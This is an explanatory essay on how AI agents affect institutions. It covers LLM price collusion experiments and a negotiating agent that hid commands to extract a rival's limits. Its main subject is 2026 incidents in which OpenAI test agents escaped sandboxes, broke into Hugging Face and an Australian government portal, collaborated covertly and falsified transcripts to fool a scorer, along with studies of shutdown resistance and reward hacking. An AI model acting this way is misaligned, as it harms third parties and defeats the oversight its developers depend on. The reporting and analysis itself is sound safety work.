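In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known early experiment. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each will earn in the long run. Two programs sold competing products, each choosing among 15 prices based only on what both had charged in the previous period. They settled on prices that earned them roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would have made over competing sellers. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both gradually returned to the high price.

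The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, which would take centuries at one price change a day. Many economists therefore doubted that it would matter in real markets.

Language models are already trained before they set any prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two firms in a market much like Calvano's. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level.

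In this market, the competitive price is 1.47 and a monopolist would charge 1.93. Agents charged 1.69 on average towards the end of the runs when they were told that a lower price usually sells more units. They charged considerably more, and together earned close to a monopolist's profit, when their instructions only repeated the aim of profit. A shop owner choosing between the two sets of instructions would have no reason to expect this result.

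To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, but only by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup, so this fear explains only part of the result. They also told some agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. According to the theory, sufficiently impatient sellers should undercut each other, but average prices hardly changed. The agents may not have been making the calculation above, even though their behaviour resembled its result.

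The result has held for newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tried Fish and colleagues' instructions on two sellers running on GPT-6-Luna in a pilot, and found that even newly started agents did not price competitively by default. In the paper's main experiments, agents checked each other's work, and collusion often continued after the reward for it had stopped.

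What the agents can see also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheaper of two identical products wins every customer. Most older learning programs ended up near the competitive price, though some took millions of periods. Language-model agents that saw their rival's past prices and set a new price every period kept prices high, and consumers received only 15 per cent of the available gains from trade. Consumers received 95 per cent when the agents saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods. A firm might choose the second design simply because it needs fewer calls to a costly model.

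The second design doesn't guarantee low prices when it competes with a different one. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full price history with one that worked from summaries but could see its rival's price. Within about 45 periods, both were charging close to the maximum. The agent with the full history stayed there, while the other sometimes undercut it slightly and took two thirds of the profit. They ran this market and their other mixed markets only once each, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. Runs with another recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also ended with high prices.

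High prices can also be easy to disrupt. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), collusion weakens when the agents differ in how patient they are or how much data they have, though differences in model size had little effect. A plain instruction not to collude lowered the average price of two patient agents to 1.04, about 29 per cent below the competitive level. The instruction is easy to add, but a seller who adopts it gives up profit, so somebody with authority over all the sellers, such as a marketplace operator, would have to require it and check compliance.

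All these markets are simulations with a few sellers. The best evidence from real markets concerns older software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in places with two or three competing stations after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, so the estimate is uncertain. Human station managers also watch nearby competitors' prices, and they colluded tacitly long before they had software. AI makes this worse if it lets sellers keep prices high in markets where people would have kept undercutting each other.

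### Why competition law struggles

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The European Union's main rule against cartels covers agreements and concerted practices. A seller who sees a rival's public price and independently decides to match it normally breaks neither rule, so investigators look for evidence of contact, such as emails, phone calls or meetings. Two pricing agents that only watch each other's prices leave no such evidence.

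Intent is just as hard to prove. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it said it would not. A cautious shop owner could ask the same question, believe the answer and still charge collusive prices. The agent's written reasoning might show what it was doing, but Bichler and colleagues warn that such explanations can be incomplete or misleading.

A legislature could forbid the high price itself instead of the agreement to charge it. Courts would then have to decide what the competitive price would have been in thousands of markets where costs and demand keep changing. They would also have to tell sellers how to set prices without considering what rivals charge, even though every sensible business considers this.

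Competition law still covers some of these cases. Sellers who adopt the same pricing software on the understanding that it will keep prices up may well have made an agreement. Officials expect companies to understand their own systems, and a senior official at the US Department of Justice said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Investigators can also rerun a pricing agent under different conditions, which they can't do with a human sales manager. But if the sellers acted in good faith and their agents never communicated, a competition authority may see that prices are too high and have no legal means of correcting them. If that became common, the legislators and regulators who set a market's rules would lose some of their control over it.

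### Agents that bargain in words

Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can also harm those they represent. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, then held about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. As in negotiations between people, friendly agents reached more deals, while assertive agents got better terms in the deals they reached.

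The agent that got the most for itself hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, a trick that wouldn't work on people. It then pressed for terms close to the other side's limit. It ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for how satisfying the other agents found the negotiation. The overall winner prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and guarded it against such tricks. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and still claimed more value than most.

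GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test whether the trick would work on stronger ones. But if a landlord's agent can find out the highest rent that the benefits agency would accept, the agency will end up paying that rent.

In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, agents acting for customers bought from agents acting for businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Businesses in such a market would gain more from investing in speed than in quality, although no customer wants that. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language models, cites research in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit such biases, harming consumers without any agreement between them.

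In Project Deal, a trial Anthropic described in 2026, Claude models completed 186 real deals, buying and selling belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. People with a stronger model got better deals on average, but those with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. The trial was small, and its participants worked for the company that made the agents, but it suggests that those who use a negotiating agent can't judge it just by looking at the deals it makes for them. A ministry would need to compare many deals, or run two models on the same case.

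### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, interacting trading programs caused a collapse in US share prices that lasted only minutes. According to the account that two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published that September, the market was already nervous that afternoon. An investment firm then started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

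High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fall spread from futures to shares and, according to Reid and colleagues, temporarily wiped out about $1 trillion of share value.

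At 2.45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Some shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few traded for a cent. Most were back near their earlier prices by about three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

The causes of the crash remain disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders. Neither account attributes the crash to one faulty program. The means of correction worked, so the crash was not an institutional loss of control.

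Recovery was possible partly because one exchange ran the futures market and had written its stopping rule in advance. No person could have understood the problem and acted within seconds, but a computer could detect it from the price. A five-second pause hurt almost nobody. Many investors also had their own view of what the shares were worth, so they had a reason to buy when prices fell too far. Finally, the exchanges had a record of every trade and the authority to cancel some of them.

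### Pausing a court, a purchase or a treaty

A procurement office has several of these advantages. It compares bids in money, can suspend its own purchases, and keeps records. European Union rules already make public buyers wait, usually at least ten days, between announcing the winner of a large contract and signing it, so that losing bidders can object. This wait helps if an agent has chosen the wrong bidder, but not if the bidders' agents have all drifted towards high prices, because the losers benefit from those prices in other tenders and have little reason to complain. There would also be no sudden fall in prices to trigger an alarm. The office would need its own estimate of a fair price, and it couldn't base that on what other offices had paid if their suppliers used similar agents.

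Courts have the authority and the records to intervene when AI agents negotiate harmful settlements, but they lack a clear sign that they should. Suppose agents for landlords and tenants settle thousands of eviction cases and come to favour terms that few tenants can keep for more than six months. A judge could suspend the cases, but each settlement looks reasonable alone, and people who settle rarely appeal. Suspending the cases would also do harm, because some landlords would go unpaid and some tenants would wait longer for repairs. Even if the court later set a settlement aside, it might not be able to return a family to a flat where somebody else now lived.

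If two governments used AI agents to negotiate over fishing rights, either could stop its own agent, but nobody could stop both, and the other government might take a sudden silence as a threat. Each side would also keep its records secret, so they might never work out together what had gone wrong. But a treaty doesn't bind a country until its representatives formally consent, and many treaties also need a parliament's approval. As long as agents only draft treaties, governments have weeks or months to reject the result. They wouldn't have that time if agents also handled urgent messages between two navies, because a ship might change course before any official had read them.

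## What AI agents have done when given access to other systems

An AI agent may enter a ministry's systems without permission, even if the ministry refuses to negotiate with agents it doesn't know. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into another AI company's servers and an Australian government portal. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this. These incidents are evidence of what the people in charge of an institution could still find out and correct when real agents acted against their wishes.

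### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant them to have no access to the internet or to each other. It left off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products to see what the models could do at their best.

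Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that got stuck found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then spent several days inside Hugging Face's systems. They ran programs on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

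Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Some assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

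The investigators also corrected the first account of why the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) had said on 21 July that the models wanted the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but believed that the automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

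Several agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One hesitated until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, then treated that post as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. According to Redwood Research, the public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, and an internal research model for most of the rest. Some of the refusals may therefore have come from copies of the same model that led the attack, which would mean that copies of one model don't always comply or refuse together. The refusals protected nobody, because the attack could go ahead with whichever agents were willing, unlike an unlawful order that needs a hundred officials and can fail if one refuses.

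### What OpenAI knew

The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during training. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the damage and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant.

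Hugging Face's security team, helped by AI agents, detected the intruders, contained them and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack with its tests only on 20 July, a day after one of its security alerts led staff to investigate. It announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI already had software that monitors what models write while they reason, but did not run it on the tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which models of this ability use tools. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

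Those rules address a familiar weakness. For about seven weeks, some people at OpenAI had seen part of the problem, but the warning didn't reach those with the authority to stop the runs. NASA's managers heard their engineers' concerns about the shuttle's seals, whereas OpenAI's leaders seem not to have had the information at all.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics institute. When this failed, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent read public and non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the government has reported evidence that it accessed anyone's personal information.

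Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

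Most of the delay occurred at OpenAI, which took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The news then took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that Albanese also objected to OpenAI's use of a general mailbox. Information Age describes it as an address for security tip-offs from the public, and the email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". This would have been a sensible way for a stranger to report a flaw, but it was a poor way for a company to report one that its own agent had already exploited.

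The government's procedures added to the confusion. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but also criticises the government. Officials' well-tested procedures were designed for malicious attacks and not for identifying this new kind of incident. Because officials were unsure whether the incident was a new kind, they did not consider its wider implications early on.

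After learning of the incident, the government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee. The government released the emails at a senator's request. In November, ministers announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable".

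Parliament has not seen the review's full report, however. By mid-November the government had published only the recommendations, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, also reported that agents might have got into three other government systems.

### Incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's agents also reached organisations that had nothing to do with either case. According to OpenAI, during the attack on Hugging Face they got into an account on each of four other services, using login details left exposed on the internet. They only read the contents of two accounts, but used the other two to help carry out the attack. They entered a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly, so an owner who hadn't noticed the intrusion would have had to wait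 for that message to learn of it.

Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. PM&C expects further cases and points to later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic of comparable incidents outside Australia. The number of known incidents depends on how hard each company looks and how much it discloses, so it isn't a measure of whose agents behave worst.

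### Whether any institution lost control

| Institution | Harm | Who noticed first | Time until the developer told it | What it could do itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents entered dozens of servers and took some private data | Its own security team | About 10 days | Shut the agents out of its servers |
| Services Australia | An agent read non-public files | OpenAI | 83 days | Repair the portal, once it knew |

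Neither institution suffered a lasting loss of control. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers but regained it after a few days. Services Australia kept running Medicare throughout. Both cases look like deviations on the severity scale of Stix and colleagues, though nobody has published a full estimate of what the attack on Hugging Face cost.

OpenAI came closest to becoming ungovernable. Its agents worked against its restrictions for weeks, which is active loss of control, and its leaders could not find out what one part of the company was doing. But they could still correct it. Once they understood the problem, they stopped the test runs, locked away the main model and paused some training. In August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

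The delays matter more for institutions outside the AI companies. The people in charge of an institution can't correct a problem until they know about it, and for 83 days Australia's ministers depended on a foreign company to tell them. The company had to discover the breach, decide that it was worth reporting and choose whom to tell. If an outside agent had changed figures instead of reading files, in the system of a benefits agency that decides 4,000 claims a day, the agency would have decided 332,000 claims using those figures after 83 days. It could in principle correct them all, but some families would already have lost their homes.

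Hugging Face did much better because it could see the intruders itself. It is a technology company with a capable security team, and it faced many active agents. A single agent that reads some files for an hour is much harder to notice, especially for an agency with old software.

Even an institution that keeps full records may not be able to rely on them. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, to deceive the scorer. In the benefits agency, one of the main advantages of AI agents over caseworkers has been a record of every decision. This remains an advantage only if the agency stores the record where the agents can't alter it.

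### Nineteen studies of dangerous properties

Before these incidents, most evidence about active loss of control came from experiments. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 such studies for evidence of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control.

| Property | Meaning | Times assessed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without direction | 3 | Weakly plausible |
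| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that produced good results in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how its work is scored | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
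| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Three of the reviewers rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to. A model that recognises a test, for instance, may only remember the questions from its training data. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would carry over to real use. A study that failed any of the three counted as speculative. One rated mostly "proceed with caution" counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one that was mostly sound counted as strong evidence.

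External validity was the most common weakness, and no study received the top rating for it. In one experiment, 16 models were given information that they were about to be shut down, and many acted to prevent it. But a model in this scenario could keep pursuing its goal only by doing something harmful, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. Another experiment trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. The models then tampered with their own reward in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, and further safety training did not eliminate this behaviour. However, the training was artificial, and the study couldn't show whether the behaviour would develop without it.

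The overall judgement, "weakly plausible", refers to the strength of this evidence, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign that the risk is low. They did not calculate how the eight properties would combine, because nobody has a tested model of that.

The verdicts depend on how strictly reviewers score the evidence. Under stricter scoring, six of the eight properties would be speculative. Under more generous scoring, the evidence for agency and strategic deception would count as strong, and situational awareness would move from weakly implausible to weakly plausible. The evidence came out weak even though the selection of studies probably favours findings of danger. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

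The review covers models only up to mid-2025 and leaves out passive loss of control, such as when a minister's staff can no longer decide claims by hand.

### What the incidents add to the experiments

Uuk and colleagues suspected that responsible researchers could never get strong external validity when testing models for the most dangerous properties, because they can't let a model attack real companies to see whether it will. OpenAI unintentionally ran such a test in 2026.

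The incidents add most to the evidence that models engage in reward hacking. Earlier studies left open whether models would cheat in seriously harmful ways without special training or prompting. OpenAI's agents cheated for days on an ordinary company test and harmed a third party in the process. They also falsified records to mislead a scorer, which is evidence of strategic deception. The evidence on situational awareness is mixed, since the agents reasoned at length about how they would be scored but were wrong.

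Some of OpenAI's agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This resembles the power-seeking that theorists have long predicted, in which a system acquires resources because they help with almost any goal. But according to OpenAI and METR, the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, which is a far more limited goal than staying in power.

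The incidents don't show how often agents behave like this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6 per cent of them. Most of the others may never have found the board, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had. The conditions were also unusual. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during such tests fell more than a hundredfold.

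Much of the evidence also comes from companies with an interest in how it looks. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and praised the company's openness. But its investigation focused on one week in July, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It did not check OpenAI's own report. For now, the public record contains only the incidents that somebody found and chose to disclose. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth.

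The incidents involve AI agents that entered institutions from outside or broke their developers' rules. None involved an institution that had handed its decisions to AI and then tried to take them back. Evidence about that would have to come from agencies that have used AI agents for years. For example, such an agency could try to decide a week's cases without AI.

### Measuring how often agents cheat

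Testers can use controlled tests to measure how often a model misbehaves, which can't be worked out from the incidents, because they choose the tasks and count every run. But the rate in a test doesn't apply directly to an office. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and OpenAI found that the same model can behave very differently with other instructions and software. Outside testers also can't usually examine models that companies keep to themselves, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

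Even a low rate of cheating would matter to the benefits agency. If its agents cheated on 1 per cent of its 4,000 daily claims, they would mishandle 40 a day. Its reviewers already had to look for 200 faulty decisions a day, but those were honest mistakes. An agent that cheats designs its work to pass the checks it expects, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the cheating. Before relying on a model, the agency would have to test it with the agency's own software and kind of claims, including some claims that no honest agent could complete.

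## The view that AI can be governed like earlier technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ordinary precautions can keep people in control of AI, provided that institutions take them. For example, a benefits agency could test an AI model before relying on it, as hospitals do with a new scanner.

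They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform economies over decades while people keep control of it without drastic new laws or a scientific breakthrough. This is their median forecast, and it leaves out military AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" would be the wrong word if AI gradually came to replace people in much of what they do. That may be true, but the minister's problem depends on whether the forecast is right.

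### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that more capable systems must gain power, as many warnings about people losing control of AI assume. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI can add to people's power in the same way, while institutions decide how much power the systems themselves get. Even a very capable model has little power over a benefits agency if it can only draft letters, but it gains a great deal once it can approve payments.

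Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay from May 2026, replies that this is true almost by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. The essay compares this to chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person working with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless.

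Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the chess example to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. But *AI is not normal technology* cites slower work in which AI has overtaken people. Predictions of protein structure had stalled at an accuracy of about 40 per cent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. AI was also already finding new mathematical proofs, and it has since gone much further in mathematics.

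The distinction between capability and power still holds despite this objection, but it becomes harder to act on. If caseworkers who overrule the AI agents usually make decisions worse, keeping caseworkers in charge means accepting worse decisions. Institutions could still choose to do so, but they would need a reason that outweighs the errors and the expense year after year, whichever party is in government.

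### How fast institutions adopt AI

The forecast of gradual change rests on a distinction between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. In Jotwell's example, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the later stages are slow because organisations have to change how they work. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

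They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool, which the American company Epic sold to hospitals for detecting sepsis, missed two thirds of cases. Its developers had let it use data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

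Even outside such areas, people used AI much less than news coverage would lead readers to expect. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours involved it. The wider economy still looked fairly ordinary in May 2026. That month, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument that AI's effects on work would be slow but rejected the argument about safety.

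Software companies have moved much faster. According to *AI is not normal technology*, engineers at some of them now write very little code by hand, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has written about 90 per cent of its own code. The essay considers smartphones and search engines, which spread within years, a better comparison than personal computers. It adds that slow adoption reflects the institutions and not the technology, so a slow start is weak evidence of where those institutions will be in fifty years.

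Adoption figures for a whole economy, like unemployment figures, are a poor guide to whether people still control an institution, because the benefits agency has too few caseworkers to affect them. Surveys of working hours also measure only the time people spend using AI, so they miss any claim that an AI agent settles with nobody involved. An office that had delegated all its work to AI could therefore appear in these surveys to use none.

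Governments don't always adopt technology cautiously, either. Australia automated the calculation of welfare debts with a formula that its own lawyers had advised against. Slow adoption gives institutions time to learn only if they adopt slowly themselves.

### Between approving everything and trusting the model

If a person has to approve every action, an organisation loses most of the benefit of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the person will end up approving actions without checking them, or that the organisation will lose to a less careful rival. They also doubt that developers can rely on training alone to make a model safe. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, and the harm depends on what the person does with it. Between these extremes, organisations can restrict what AI systems can access, monitor and audit them,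 stop them automatically when something goes wrong, and make their actions reversible.

This fits what forty reviewers can do at the benefits agency, where random samples keep the minister informed even though nobody can read every decision. Critics doubt that the methods will keep working. *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (Prospect, 2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and point out that developers can catch it by inspecting a model's internals and using other AI. *AI is not normal technology* calls this confidence hubris and suggests that the problem may have no solution.

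OpenAI left the monitoring software off during its tests. This gives some support to the view that AI can be governed like earlier technologies, because a known method would probably have worked, but it also gives some support to the opposing view, because nobody used that method.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. Factory work changed in a similar way, from manual labour to monitoring and programming machines. They also cite the sociologist Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers, and would keep many of these tasks long after software could drive on motorways.

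If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will remain necessary, which weakens the argument that governments and companies will stop needing them. But people can be employed to supervise a system without being able to judge it, as would happen at the agency once its experienced caseworkers retired. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that organisations will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, leaving fewer points where a person can see what is happening. They expect the risk of damaging failures to hold organisations back.

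### Whether poor control is bad business

That expectation depends on who bears the losses when AI fails. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," and their main evidence is what happened to four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture, introduced its cars cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, did worse on safety and lost its licence, and by early 2025 it was about to close. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics often accused of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though its eventual losses were still unknown.

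Narayanan and Kapoor think the safer company did better partly because it was safer. Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, and Cruise fell behind largely because regulators revoked its licence, not through market pressure alone. The essay's historical examples also support the case for regulation. American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators competed by neglecting safety, and stopped once the law made them bear more of the cost. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that careful companies can win where accidents are visible and regulators can punish careless ones.

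Social media companies turned out differently, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The companies' recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. TikTok's success pushed rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations, while regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually find out whether a car was at fault in a crash, and its maker's reputation suffers at once if it was, but researchers still can't agree how much social media feeds contribute to teenage depression or divisions within a country. Societies have also had over a century to develop standards for transport, and in the early decades of the car people generally didn't consider safety the manufacturer's job.

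The benefits agency looks much more like social media. A family that loses its home after an agent misreads a lease may blame the landlord, the rules or itself, and it can't take its claim to a competing ministry. The software supplier sells to the agency, which may be happy with a cheap system that generates few appeals.

AI developers may not suffer much from a visible failure. Lawfare observed that the attack on Hugging Face also worked as a product demonstration, because it showed that OpenAI's agents were powerful enough to break into another company's servers, though it did not suggest that OpenAI had staged the attack. As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail, and customers can't punish failures they never hear about. *AI is not normal technology* adds that developers are racing each other. Some of their staff believe that the best way to prevent a catastrophe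 is to build a safe superintelligence first, which gives even conscientious people a reason to hurry.

### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that could show whether AI will outclass people generally. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought both tasks depend so much on chance that skilled people already perform close to the limit.

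A year later, *AI is not normal technology* said that both predictions were "already being falsified". It cited the Forecasting Research Institute, which had found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public but about 20 per cent worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters by mid-2027.

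That is fast progress, but models could match the best people without refuting the prediction, which is only that they won't do meaningfully better. Extending a trend line can't settle the matter either, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to flatten out near the level of the best people. Their prediction will be tested if models reach that level and keep improving.

On persuasion, the essay cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised earlier tests for this reason, including one in which participants could lose at most a £20 bonus. The essay's other examples are suicides linked to chatbots and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. Those acts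 were against the people's own interests, but the cases don't show how much the chatbots contributed, or whether a trained human persuader would have had less influence.

Neither prediction had failed on this evidence, though the one about forecasting was more likely to fail. Even if both held, an institution could have trouble, because an agent only as persuasive as a good salesman could speak to every caseworker in the agency on the same afternoon.

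### What would matter most

Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements soon resolved the doubt, because whether it would hit was already determined. No measurement could do this for nuclear war, which depends on what people decide. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI is like nuclear war in this respect, because the danger depends on billions of choices about how to use it. OpenAI's failure to switch on its monitoring is an example of such a choice.

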